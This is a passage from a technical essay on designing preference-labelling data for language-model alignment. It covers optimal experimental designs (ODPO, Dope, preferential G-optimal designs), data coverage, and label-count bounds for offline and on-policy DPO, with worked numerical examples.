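Suppose the starting model produces A with probability 0.98 and B and C with probability 0.01 each. With three affinely independent responses in two dimensions, the centred variance of a response with probability p is 1/p − 1. This is about 0.02 for A and 99 for B and C, whereas the lowest achievable maximum is 2. Two independent draws give the same response with probability 0.98² + 2 × 0.01², so about 961 of 1,000 comparisons pair a response with itself. About 20 compare A with B and another 20 compare A with C, while B and C are compared only about once in 5,000 comparisons.

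The uniform design gives each response a probability of 1/3, so every centred variance is 3 − 1 = 2, which matches the theorem. However, a third of the draws are wasted because they compare a response with itself. A design that puts 1/3 on each of the three distinct pairs avoids this, and its largest prediction variance is also 2. The two values are not directly comparable, because the centred variance is for the gap between a response and the average, while the pair design's variance is for the gap between two responses. The last column of the table uses the gap between two responses for all the designs.

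| How the pairs are drawn | Share of repeats | Largest centred variance | Largest variance of a reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently from the starting model | 96% | 99 | 100 |
| From the starting model, repeats thrown away | 0% | – | 3.9 |
| Independently and uniformly | 33% | 2 | 3 |
| Uniformly over the three distinct pairs | 0% | – | 2 |

Uniform independent draws need 1.5 times as many labels as the pair design, because a third of those labels are wasted. The difference shrinks as the number of responses grows. With 12 affinely independent responses, the largest variance is 12 for independent draws and 11 for the pair design, a difference of 9%.

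In the second row, discarding pairs of identical responses, which nobody would pay a judge to compare, reduces the largest variance from 100 to 3.9. This moves the expense from labelling to generation, because the developer has to draw about 25 pairs to find one usable pair. A filter for exact duplicates would provide most of the benefit of an optimal design if exact duplicates were the only problem. However, a language model seldom writes exactly the same long answer twice, but it writes many that are nearly the same, and the filter lets these through. A design handles near-duplicates without a special rule, because their difference vectors are short and contribute little to M.

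When preferences are close to 50–50, the variance of a reward difference estimated from n labels is roughly 4/n times the figure in the table. With 1,000 labels, the pair design gives a standard error of about 0.09 for every reward difference, while drawing from the starting model gives 0.63 for the difference between B and C. These errors carry over to the target policy, which divides rewards by γ. With γ = 0.1, an error of 0.09 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of about 2.4, and an error of 0.63 changes them by a factor of more than 500.

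### Unequal information in the labels

So far every label has been equally noisy, but under the Bradley-Terry model they are not. Let w be the weights that turn features into reward, so that the judge prefers the first response with probability p = σ(wᵀz). The label is a yes or a no, and its variance is p(1−p). The slope of the logistic function is also p(1−p), so this is how fast the probability changes when the reward gap changes. The information in a label is the squared slope divided by the variance, which is p(1−p) once more. The information matrix becomes

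M_w = Σ ξ(z) p(1−p) zzᵀ.

The factor p(1−p) is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 for a reward gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, the judge picks the better response 98% of the time, so the label provides almost no information about whether the gap is 4 or 5.

Weighting by p(1−p), where p is the probability that the better response wins, works against the extreme contrasts that an unweighted pair design would select. With a single feature of weight 1, a comparison with difference z has information z²p(1−p). This is 0.20 at z = 1, peaks at 0.44 near z = 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time, and falls to 0.17 at z = 5. If the weight were 2, the best difference would be 1.2, so the developer would need to know the weight to choose the best comparison for estimating it.

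Statisticians call a design locally optimal if it is best for one assumed value of the unknown weights. Graßhoff and Schwabe (2008) studied such designs for marketing research questionnaires in *Optimal design for the Bradley–Terry paired comparison model*. They found that changing the weights substantially changes the structure of the best design, not only how it divides the budget.

The three responses above illustrate this. If A, B and C have equal rewards, the best design splits the labels evenly over the three pairs. If their rewards are instead 0, 2 and 4, C would almost always be preferred to A, and the best design drops that pair. It gives half the labels to A against B and half to B against C, and estimates the gap between A and C by adding the other two gaps. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) proves that when a D-optimal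 design uses the fewest comparisons that can connect all the alternatives, those comparisons always form a single chain. With four alternatives, for instance, such a design never consists of comparing one of them with each of the other three.

There are a few ways to choose a design when the weights are unknown. The preprint of Graßhoff and Schwabe's paper, *Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Paired Comparison Model*, proposes maximin efficient designs. Such a design makes the lowest efficiency, relative to the locally optimal design at each possible value of the weights, as high as possible. A developer can also label some data first, estimate the weights, and compute a design from the estimate. The simplest option is to ignore the weights p(1−p) and use the unweighted design.

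Ignoring the weight p(1−p) is safe if rewards are confined to a narrow range. Suppose no reward gap within a prompt exceeds B. Then p(1−p) is always between κ = σ(B)(1 − σ(B)) and 1/4. The largest variance is at most d/κ under the unweighted optimal design and at least 4d under any design, so the unweighted design needs at most 1/(4κ) times as many labels as the best one. That factor is 2.4 when B is 2, 14 when B is 4, and about 5,500 when B is 10.

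The actual loss can be far smaller than the guarantee allows. With rewards of 0, 2 and 4, where the guarantee is a factor of 14, an even split over the three pairs needs only about 12% more labels than the best design to reach the same largest variance. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that γ shrinks as the allowed size of the weights, R, grows, which keeps reward gaps below a fixed limit. Without that assumption, the number of labels they need grows by a factor of e^(4γR).

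Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, used a simulation to measure how much worse a design performs when it ignores the weights. They used 400 prompts with two answers each, 36 features and 500 labels, and averaged the results over 100 runs. For the plug-in designs in the table, they collected the first 100 to 400 labels with the unweighted design, estimated the weights, and collected the rest with a design computed from that estimate. The last row uses the true weights, which no developer would know. The ranking loss is the average number of wrongly ordered pairs per prompt.

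| Design | Largest prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 15.8 | 0.107 |
| Plug-in after 400 labels | 19.8 | 0.104 |
| Plug-in after 300 labels | 30.5 | 0.103 |
| Plug-in after 200 labels | 65.8 | 0.114 |
| Plug-in after 100 labels | 100.4 | 0.142 |
| True weights known | 9.2 | 0.092 |

Using the true weights would have cut the largest error by about 40%, but using estimated weights did not. Switching to estimated weights after 100 labels made the largest error about six times as high as never switching, presumably because the design relied on a bad estimate. Switching later gave slightly lower ranking loss than the unweighted design, but the difference was little more than the noise between runs. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that plug-in designs are not worth the trouble. That seems right for budgets of this size, although with many thousands of labels the early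 estimate would be much better and the conclusion might change.

### ODPO

Scheid and colleagues built a complete labelling procedure on the pair design, which they call ODPO. The developer starts with a pool of prompts, samples K responses to each, and turns every response into a feature vector. The procedure then has four steps:

1. List the difference vectors of all pairs within each prompt.
2. Run Frank-Wolfe on them until the largest prediction variance is within a chosen factor 1 + ε of the optimum.
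3. For a budget of n labels, request n times each pair's weight, rounded up.
4. Fit the reward weights once to all the labels, with a small penalty on large weights, and restrict the result to the unit ball.

The fitted weights are then used to choose the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. Scheid and colleagues judge these choices by their simple regret, which is the most reward lost on any one prompt.

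Their guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that reward is exactly linear in known features, and that both the feature vectors and the true weights have length at most 1. The last assumption limits reward gaps to 2, so p(1−p) is at least 0.1 everywhere and the unweighted design suffices. The guarantee also requires n ≥ d².

The argument is short. Let a* be the best response to some prompt and â the one that the fitted weights ŵ choose. Since â has the highest estimated reward, ŵᵀ(a* − â) is at most zero, and subtracting it can only make the regret larger:

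wᵀ(a* − â) ≤ (w − ŵ)ᵀ(a* − â).

The right-hand side is at most the product of two lengths. The first is the error in the weights, measured with the information matrix of the whole dataset, which is of order √d up to logarithmic factors. The second is the square root of the prediction variance of a* − â, which the design keeps below √((1+ε)d/n) for every pair. Their product gives a regret of order d/√n. The design has to control every pair, as the G criterion does, because nobody knows in advance which pair will be (a*, â).

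Scheid and colleagues also prove that no way of choosing n pairs can guarantee a better rate. Their proof uses a case with d unknown weights, each so close to zero that n labels leave a fixed chance of getting its sign wrong. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by about 1/√n, so the total loss is again of order d/√n. This lower bound is for the worst case over reward functions and response sets, so an adaptive rule might still do better on an easier problem.

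The two bounds depend on d and n in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, but differ greatly in size. For 100 features and 10,000 labels, the upper bound on expected regret is about 75 and the lower bound is about 0.0017. Regret cannot exceed 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the upper bound is uninformative with 10,000 labels. It falls below 2 only after roughly 33 million. The theory does establish how regret scales: halving it takes about four times as many labels, and keeping it constant when the number of features doubles also takes about four times as many.

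Rounding can also make the developer label every pair in the pool. The published algorithm starts Frank-Wolfe from a uniform distribution over all pairs. Frank-Wolfe never quite reduces these starting weights to zero, so step 3 would round even the tiny ones up to one label. The developer can avoid this by starting from a small set of pairs, or by deleting pairs with negligible weight and rescaling the rest.

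The developer also needs the whole pool before computing the design. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time and the developer must choose one pair for each on arrival, no algorithm can guarantee that regret goes to zero. Suppose that the responses to every prompt but the last differ only in length, and the responses to the last differ only in whether they cite a source. All labels but one are then about length, and the single label on citations is not enough to determine which response to the last prompt is better, however large n becomes. A developer who had the full pool from the start would have sent the last prompt to the judges many times.

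Scheid and colleagues present ODPO with a proof but no experiments, so their paper gives no evidence about how it performs on real labels.

### Dope

A judge who has read five answers to a question can rank all five, which gives more information than picking the better of two. Mukherjee and colleagues designed Dope (D-optimal preference elicitation) for these rankings. For L prompts with K answers each, the design sets how often each prompt goes to the judges, always with its full list of answers.

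The ranking model, called Plackett-Luce, extends the Bradley-Terry model from two answers to any number. The judge picks the top answer with probability proportional to e^reward, then picks the second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on.

To extend the theory to lists, Mukherjee and colleagues represent prompt i by a matrix Aᵢ whose columns are the difference vectors of all pairs of its answers. The information matrix is M = Σ ξ(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ, and the prediction variance of a prompt is the trace of AᵢᵀM⁻¹Aᵢ, which is the sum of the prediction variances of all K(K−1)/2 pairs in its list. They prove that the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem still holds. The designs that maximise the determinant of M are the same ones that minimise the largest prediction variance over prompts, and they are exactly the designs for which that largest variance equals d. At most d(d+1)/2 prompts need to be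 labelled.

The proof follows the original one, with matrices in place of vectors. For every prompt, the variances of all its pairs sum to at most d, whereas a design over single pairs only limits each variance to d.

A case adapted from Mukherjee and colleagues shows why sampling prompts uniformly can fail. Suppose there are 2,000 prompts with two answers each. The answers differ in the same way in 1,999 of them and in a second way in the last one. Uniform sampling gives that prompt one in 2,000 labels, so its prediction variance is 2,000. The optimal design gives it half of the labels and the other prompts the other half, which lowers the largest variance to 2. Real collections of prompts are rarely this lopsided, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling is often competitive when the features are spread evenly.

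Their error bounds assume, like ODPO's, that feature vectors and weights have length at most 1. The bound on the largest squared prediction error then falls in proportion to d²/n, and the bound on the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs falls exponentially in n once n is large enough. The prediction error bound also contains K⁶, so going from two answers to five multiplies it by 244. This dependence on K is less convincing, because longer rankings contain more information. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute it to a borrowed inequality that may not be tight, and they prove no lower bound. In their own small test, the problem became somewhat easier with longer lists, though the error margins were wide.

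They ran four simulations, each repeated 100 times. Two used random vectors in place of text. The other two used real questions and answers, one from Nectar, a public dataset with answers from several OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the other from a preference dataset that Anthropic released. An encoder turned each question and each answer into 768 numbers, which a random projection reduced to ten for Nectar and six for the Anthropic data. The features were the products of every question number with every answer number.

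The baselines were uniform sampling, an optimal design on each prompt's average feature vector, sampling from clusters of prompts, and APO, an earlier adaptive method that picks the most uncertain pair next. In the simulation where judges scored each random answer instead of ranking the list, Dope's ranking loss fell fastest, with uniform sampling, the averaged design and APO close behind. The table shows the results for rankings.

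| Data | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Features | Rankings used by the closest rivals | Rankings Dope needed for the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 400 | 4 | 36 | 100 | 60 |
| Nectar | 2,000 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 150 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 2 | 36 | 1,000 | 300 |

The threefold reduction in labels comes from tests with simulated judges. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a linear reward model to the real preferences in each dataset and used it to generate the rankings, so the simulated judges satisfied the method's main assumption exactly. These judges also answered independently each time they saw the same prompt, which a person with a settled opinion would not do. The simulations show that Dope finds informative prompts when reward is linear in a few dozen features, but not how much it would reduce labeling with human judges and a reward that the features capture only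 in part. The tests also did not include training a language model on the results.

Counting each ranking equally also favours longer lists, because a judge takes longer to order five answers than to compare two. This matters for choosing K but does not affect the comparison within each row, where every method except APO sends whole lists to the judges. Computing the design took little time by comparison. A general-purpose solver took about 5 seconds for 100 prompts and 50 seconds for 800, and at that rate 100,000 prompts would take under two hours.

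Both ODPO and Dope date from 2024. Later work, such as *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* and the 2026 papers by Han and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, has tied the choice of comparisons more closely to the policy being trained. One limitation of the 2024 methods is that they choose only among responses already sampled. If π₀ almost never produces a good answer to a prompt, the pool probably doesn't contain one, and no choice of pairs from it can make up for that.

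## What is data coverage, and what does poor coverage cost?

When a developer draws both responses from a policy π, the labels carry information only about the ways in which π's responses differ. The responses of the target policy π* may differ in other ways. Coverage compares the two policies. It is the smallest number C for which

V(π*) ≤ C · V(π),

where V is the feature covariance within prompts. This is an inequality between matrices. It means that for every list of weights u, the weighted sum uᵀφ varies at most C times as much under π* as under π.

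The squared error of the estimated weights scales with 1/n and with the inverse of V(π), so a developer who samples from π may need up to C times as many labels as one who could sample from π*.

### Coverage and the density ratio

The prompt in the previous section has three responses, A, B and C, with feature vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and π₀ gives them probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Suppose π* is uniform. With γ = 0.1, this requires B and C each to have a reward only 0.46 higher than A's.

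Two directions are enough to find the coverage. The weights (1, 1) give a sum that is 1 for B and C and 0 for A. Its variance is 0.0196 under π₀ and 0.222 under π*, a ratio of 11.3. The weights (1, −1) give a sum that separates B from C. Its variance is 0.02 under π₀ and 0.667 under π*, a ratio of 33.3. No other direction has a higher ratio, so the coverage is 33.3. The earlier table gives the same ratio, since the largest variance of a reward difference was 100 for pairs drawn from π₀ and 3 for pairs drawn uniformly.

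Many papers use a cruder measure, the density ratio, which is the largest value of π*(a|x)/π(a|x) over all prompts and responses. Here it is (1/3)/0.01, which is also 33.3, but the two measures can differ widely. Suppose the only feature is length, with the values −1, 0 and 1 for short, medium and long answers. If π₀ gives these answers probabilities 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001, and π* gives them 0.001, 0.4995 and 0.4995, the density ratio is about 500. The variance of length is the same under both policies, so the coverage is 1. Almost all the evidence about the weight on length comes from comparisons of short and medium answers, and the linear model extrapolates from these to long answers. This helps if reward is linear in length. If people like medium answers but dislike long ones, the extrapolation is wrong, and the density ratio better reflects that risk.

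Kim and colleagues show that coverage never exceeds the density ratio. For any weights u, the variance of uᵀφ under π* is at most its mean squared distance under π* from any fixed point, including its average under π. When the fixed point is that average, the mean squared distance is at most the density ratio times the variance of uᵀφ under π.

They also bound the density ratio itself. Let r be the distance between the weights of two linear softmax policies, and suppose no feature vector is longer than 1. Moving from one policy to the other multiplies a response's unscaled probability by at most e^r, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one contributes at most another e^r. So

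C ≤ density ratio ≤ e^(2r).

For the three responses, r is about 6.5 and the bound is about 430,000, far above the true coverage of 33.3. But coverage can grow exponentially with r. If r doubles while π* stays uniform, π₀ produces B and C about once each in 9,600 draws, and coverage rises to about 3,200. A small γ makes large distances likely, because the weights that separate π* from π₀ are the reward weights divided by γ.

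### The lower bound for offline learners

An offline learner gets all its comparisons from a fixed policy, usually π₀. Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, prove that no such learner can avoid paying for coverage. For n labelled pairs drawn from π₀, there are cases where the expected error in the weights is at least of order

√(C/n),

up to factors that depend on the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, as usual, but C multiplies the whole bill. The result applies to every method of estimation, so replacing DPO with a reward model or a cleverer loss cannot beat it. If the responses come from some other model, that model's coverage takes the place of π₀'s.

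The hard case has one prompt and d possible responses, each with its own weight. The target policy π* is close to uniform, while π₀ strongly favours one response and almost never produces a second one. The learner knows everything except the second response's exact reward. That reward doesn't affect the labels of comparisons that leave the response out, so only comparisons that include it help to estimate the reward. If π₀ produces the response with probability q, about 2qn of the n comparisons include it, and no method can distinguish candidate rewards that differ by less than about 1/√(qn). Since π* gives the response a probability of about 1/d, the coverage C is about 1/(dq), and the error is of order √(dC/n).

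With ten responses and q equal to 1 in 100,000, the coverage is about 10,000. A million comparisons drawn from π₀ would include the rare response about 20 times. If preferences are close to even, 20 labels give its reward a standard error of about 0.45. A million comparisons drawn from the uniform target would include it about 180,000 times, which reduces the standard error to about 0.005.

Kim and colleagues also construct an example in which d responses are all equally rare under π₀. The learner has to estimate each weight from a separate small share of the comparisons, and the errors add up.

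Poor coverage can harm DPO in a different way. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline DPO needs a bounded density ratio between π₀ and every policy it might learn, while the two-stage method, a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, needs this only for policies within a limited Kullback-Leibler divergence of π₀. The DPO loss depends only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't stop the policy from moving probability onto responses that π₀ never produces. The two-stage method samples from the current policy during training and penalises such responses when they appear. These samples need no labels, but they add no information about the reward, so the lower bound of Kim and colleagues still applies.

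### Finding a rare response and labelling it

The offline bound assumes that the developer labels every pair drawn from π₀. A developer could instead draw many responses and send only the unusual ones to the judge. Poor coverage would then require generating more responses, which is cheap, but the number of labels could stay small.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, separate these two costs. In their framework the learner finds out about a response's features only by sampling the response, from π₀ or from any other policy in the linear softmax family. Rewards have a range of 1, and C here is the density ratio. They prove that a learner must either ask for a number of labels proportional to the number of possible responses, or sample at least about

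min( e^(γ²d/2), e^(1/(2γ)), C )

responses. The proof hides one good response among many. The learner can search for weights θ whose policy makes the hidden response likely, which takes a number of tries exponential in d. Or it can keep sampling from π₀ until the response turns up, which takes about C draws. With γ = 0.05 and at least 8,000 features, the first two terms in the minimum are at least e^10, or about 22,000, so for any C below that the learner has to pay the full price of coverage before it finds anything.

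Foster and colleagues match this bound, up to polynomial factors, with an algorithm called SpannerSampling. Its first phase draws many pairs of responses from π₀ and computes each pair's prediction variance, using the information matrix of the pairs already labelled. It requests labels only for pairs whose variance exceeds a threshold. Near-duplicates of earlier pairs fall below the threshold, so the number of labelled pairs stays bounded however many the algorithm draws. A second phase fits the reward and samples from the resulting policy, ignoring the estimated reward wherever the first phase left it too uncertain. In total, the algorithm needs on the order of d²/(γ · min(ε, γ)) labels to come within ε of the best value of the regularised objective. The number of labels does not depend on C, which affects only how many responses the algorithm samples.

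I find this the most useful distinction in the literature on coverage because the two costs differ so much for human-labelled data. Using it requires features good enough to distinguish unusual responses before anyone has judged them.

Standard DPO does not filter in this way, so it needs more labels when coverage is poor. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example that has only two possible responses, where π₀ almost never produces the better one. Until the better response appears, every comparison pairs the common response with itself, which provides no signal for changing the policy. Even if DPO samples from its latest policy after every label, it can fail to make useful progress for ½e^(1/(8γ)) labels. That is about 134,000 labels for γ = 0.01 but only 6 for γ = 0.05, so the guaranteed delay is severe only when γ is at the low end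 of its usual range.

Xie and colleagues add a bonus to the DPO loss that pushes the policy towards responses unlike those it has already tried. With this bonus, the number of labels needed no longer depends on π₀'s coverage. But the bonus also makes the training problem non-convex, and Foster and colleagues note that nobody knows how to solve it in polynomial time, even for linear softmax policies.

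### How on-policy DPO improves its own coverage

On-policy DPO has no exploration bonus and no filter. In the version that Kim and colleagues analyse, each round has three steps:

1. Draw n prompts, and two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Have the judge label the pairs.
3. Minimise the DPO loss on this batch alone, with the original π₀ still in the loss, and use the result as the next policy.

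The first batch comes from π₀, so its coverage is as bad as an offline learner's. But if the batch is large enough for the learner to learn anything from it, the next policy is closer to π* and therefore has better coverage. This makes the second batch more informative than the first, and the third more informative than the second.

To make this precise, let C(r) be the worst coverage of π* by any policy whose weights are within distance r of the target's. Suppose the current policy is within r_k. Fitting the batch bounds the error in predicted preferences, and the logistic function turns this into an error in reward differences. The covariance V of the current policy turns that into an error in the weights. Coverage enters at the last step, when the argument exchanges the current policy's covariance for the target's. The result is a recursion for the error radius:

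r_{k+1}² = ξ · C(r_k), with r₀ = R,

where R is the largest distance that the analysis allows between π₀ and π*, and ξ is proportional to 1/n. When γ is about 1/R, ξ is roughly R²/n, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of features.

Suppose R = 5 and coverage grows with distance r as C(r) = e^(1.84r). Then C(5) ≈ 10,000, which is within the limit of e^10 ≈ 22,000. With 20,000 labels per round, the recursion runs as follows.

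| Round | Error radius before | Worst coverage at that radius | Error radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10,000 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 670 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 5.4 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.04 |

The first round reduces the radius by less than a third, but this improves coverage fifteenfold. By the third round, coverage is almost as good as the target's own, and the error falls below 0.1 after 60,000 labels. Further rounds help little, because the radius cannot fall below √ξ, which is about 0.035 for this batch size.

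With 10,000 labels per round, the same recursion gives r₁² = 0.0025 × 10,000 = 25, so the radius stays at 5 in every round. The method works only when the number of labels per round is above a threshold.

Kim and colleagues prove that the same behaviour holds in general, assuming that C(r) does not grow too irregularly and that the target's responses vary in every direction of feature space. If n exceeds a multiple of C(R), then with high probability the squared error in the weights after K rounds is at most the larger of two terms. The first is a noise floor of order R²/n, without the factor C that an offline learner incurs. The second is R²η^(2K), where η is below 1, so it shrinks by a constant factor every round. The squared error also bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the learned policy and π*.

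### Offline and on-policy label counts

In the worst case, an offline learner needs at least about C/ε² labels to reach an error ε in the weights. On-policy DPO needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with a batch of about R²/ε² or C labels, whichever is larger. The table uses C = 10⁴ and R = 5 and again ignores constants.

| Error | Offline labels | On-policy batch | Rounds | On-policy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
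| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁴ | 10⁴ | 3 | 3 × 10⁴ |
| 0.1 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 4 | 4 × 10⁴ |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 7 | 1.75 × 10⁶ |

For a rough answer, the two methods need about the same number of labels, since both need enough to achieve coverage once. For an error of 0.1, on-policy training needs about 4% as many labels as the other method. At the pace of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators, 40,000 labels would take 13 to 20 weeks and a million would take six to ten years.

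Equal batches also use more labels than necessary. The number of labels needed to shrink the radius by a given factor is proportional to C(r)/r², which is large when r is large, because coverage is poor, and when r is small, because r² is small. Kim and colleagues show that if C(r) grows fast enough with r, a developer can start with a large batch, reduce the size each round, and finish with one batch sized for the required accuracy. In the example above, batches of 20,000, 5,000, 1,500 and 10,000 bring the error below 0.1 with 36,500 labels instead of 60,000.

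These figures show how the number of labels needed scales, but they are not reliable estimates of how many to collect. The published recursion multiplies ξ by 52e^(4γR), by a factor that grows with the number of features, and by the inverse of the target's smallest feature variance. With 100 features, γR = 1 and the most favourable target, these factors multiply to about 28 million. Taken literally, the recursion would then require first batches of more than 10¹¹ labels for a coverage of 10⁴. The comparison is also between a guarantee for on-policy DPO and a worst case for offline learning, so the gap may be smaller on an easier problem.

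### Where the improvement can fail

The advantage of on-policy sampling in this analysis is that it needs fewer labels. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, instead count training steps and give the learner exact gradients, as if it had unlimited labels. Drawing responses uniformly then shrinks the error by a constant factor at each step. If the sampler also draws pairs in which the current policy has made one response more likely and the other less likely, the error is roughly squared at each step (quadratic convergence). They treat ordinary on-policy DPO as a form of uniform sampling in this respect, so it does not converge faster. A sampler can therefore improve coverage without speeding up optimisation, or vice versa.

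Sampling from the current policy does not guarantee better coverage under every training method. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method that repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise expected reward. They measure coverage by the expected number of draws needed to see an optimal response, which is at most six for the starting model in their example. REINFORCE then makes the optimal response exponentially rare, while the average reward rises because good but suboptimal responses replace bad ones. Training stalls because a response that the policy almost never produces has little effect on the gradient. This happens even with exact gradients, and a penalty for moving away from π₀ does not prevent it.

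The result is consistent with Kim and colleagues' theorem. Their version of DPO solves a complete estimation problem in each round, with a batch large enough to bring the policy closer to π*, whereas REINFORCE takes small steps that only have to raise the reward. But many real training runs also take a limited number of gradient steps per batch, so they may not get the full benefit of the theorem.

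The remedies also conflict. Huang and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the penalty's reference from π₀ to the latest policy, and prove that this prevents the collapse. Kim and colleagues advise against this for on-policy DPO. If every round starts from the previous policy and applies the full reward again, K rounds produce a policy proportional to π₀ exp(K·r/γ), which concentrates on the single best response as K grows. That suits a developer who wants the highest reward, as Huang and colleagues do, but not one who wants π*, which deliberately keeps a spread of answers.

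Even if Kim and colleagues' assumptions hold, the first batch comes from π₀ and must be larger than the coverage threshold. The developer cannot check this beforehand, because C depends on the unknown target. A good pre-training score is not a reliable sign of good coverage either. In a graph reasoning task in *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a model's coverage sometimes got worse while its divergence from its training data fell steadily. If π₀ produces the responses that matter once in a million draws, a first batch of 10,000 pairs will probably contain none of them, and the second batch will come from a policy that has learned nothing about them. Kim and colleagues remove the threshold by using their precomputed design starting with the first batch.

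## How can a design fixed before training remove the dependence on coverage?

Coverage depends on the unknown π*, but a developer can choose a design that covers every policy in the linear softmax family, and therefore π*. Kim and colleagues build such a design, the preferential G-optimal design, from the feature vectors alone. They prove that two rounds of DPO are enough with this design, however rarely π₀ produces the responses that matter.

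### Building the design

The construction has four steps:

1. For each prompt x, find the centred G-optimal design over its responses, which exists by the centred theorem. Call it π^c(a|x), and call its average feature vector φ̄(x).
2. Subtract this average from the features of every response: ψ(x,a) = φ(x,a) − φ̄(x).
3. Pool the vectors ψ(x,a) from all prompts and find an ordinary G-optimal design μ for them.
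4. Keep only the total weight m(x) that μ gives to each prompt, and go back to the designs from step 1 for the responses: π^g(x,a) = m(x)·π^c(a|x).

To draw a comparison, the developer picks a prompt with probability m(x) and then draws two responses to it independently from π^c.

Kim and colleagues admit that the last step is unintuitive, since it discards half of what step 3 computed. It does so because μ is a design for scoring responses one at a time. Suppose one prompt has two responses, and the only feature is length, with values 0 and 1. After centring, the values are −½ and ½. Their squares are equal, so every distribution over the two responses has the same information matrix and is G-optimal. One such distribution always picks the longer response, so two draws from it would always compare that response with itself. The design from step 1 gives each response a probability of ½, so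 half of the comparisons are between different responses and therefore useful.

### Why the largest variance is at most d²

Let V_x be the feature covariance for prompt x under π^c. The whole design has covariance V(π^g) = Σ m(x)V_x. Kim and colleagues prove that for every prompt and response,

ψ(x,a)ᵀ V(π^g)⁻¹ ψ(x,a) ≤ d².

The proof rests on one fact about matrices. For an invertible covariance matrix A, the inequality vᵀA⁻¹v ≤ t holds exactly when vvᵀ ≤ tA, in the same matrix sense as in the definition of coverage. By the centred theorem, ψᵀV_x⁻¹ψ is at most d for every response to x, so

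ψ(x,a)ψ(x,a)ᵀ ≤ d·V_x.

Now average both sides over μ. The left side becomes the information matrix M(μ) from step 3. The right side depends only on the prompt, so its average uses only the prompt weights m(x), and it becomes d·V(π^g). Therefore M(μ) ≤ d·V(π^g). Inverting both matrices reverses the inequality, which gives

ψᵀV(π^g)⁻¹ψ ≤ d·ψᵀM(μ)⁻¹ψ ≤ d·d.

The last step holds because μ is G-optimal for the vectors ψ.

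One factor of d comes from the designs within prompts and the other from the design across prompts. The first is often smaller in practice. If no prompt's responses span more than k dimensions, the bound becomes d·k. The proof is the same but uses pseudo-inverses, which invert a matrix only on the directions where it isn't zero. A dozen responses span at most 11 dimensions, so with 768 features the bound is 8,448 instead of 589,824.

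### Prompts with separate features

The bound can still be loose. Suppose each prompt x has its own block of k_x features, which are zero for every other prompt, and the block sizes add up to d. The covariance V(π^g) then splits into blocks m(x)V_x. A response to x has a centred variance of at most k_x within its block, and so at most k_x/m(x) under the whole design. The largest of these ratios is minimized when they are all equal, which happens when m(x) = k_x/d and makes each ratio d.

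Kim and colleagues' construction finds these weights because, in step 3, the determinant of the information matrix is a constant times the product of m(x)^(k_x), which is largest at m(x) = k_x/d. Suppose one prompt has three affinely independent responses and another has two, so the blocks have sizes 2 and 1 and d = 3. The design gives the first prompt two thirds of the labels and the second one third, and draws uniformly from each prompt's responses. The largest variance is then 2/(2/3) = 3 for the first prompt and 1/(1/3) = 3 for the second, while the general bound is 9.

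These weights do not depend on how often users send each prompt. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a similar example in which a G-optimal design puts weight 1/d on each of d contexts (the counterpart of prompts), however rare some are. Using the design directly gives no better guarantee than sampling contexts at their natural frequency does, so the paper's method mixes the design with a second distribution. Kim and colleagues also use a mixture, in which half of each batch consists of prompts sampled at their natural frequency.

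### Can d² be reduced to d?

Kim and colleagues left open whether better prompt weights could reduce the bound from d² to a multiple of d in general. No later paper appears to have settled this, but a small example shows that better weights cannot do so if the per-prompt designs from step 1 stay fixed.

Take d features and d prompts. Prompt i has one distinctive response, with a 1 in feature i and zeros elsewhere. It also has a response whose features are all zero, and d − 1 responses that each have a tiny value s in one of the other features. These d + 1 responses are affinely independent, so step 1 gives each of them a probability of 1/(d + 1), however small s is. Apart from terms of order s², the variance of feature i under the whole design is then m(i)·d/(d + 1)². The distinctive response has a centred value of d/(d + 1) in that feature, so its prediction variance is about

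[d/(d + 1)]² ÷ [m(i)·d/(d + 1)²] = d/m(i).

Some prompt must have a weight of 1/d or less, so the largest variance is about d² whatever the prompt weights are.

Step 1 treats each prompt separately, so it gives equal weight to estimating the tiny differences within prompt i, even though the same features are much easier to estimate from other prompts. With 100 features, 98% of the comparisons are between near-duplicates or between a response and itself. Drawing the distinctive response and the all-zero response with probability ½ each would lower the largest variance to about d, and would require about 1/25 as many labels to estimate the reward gap between them equally well.

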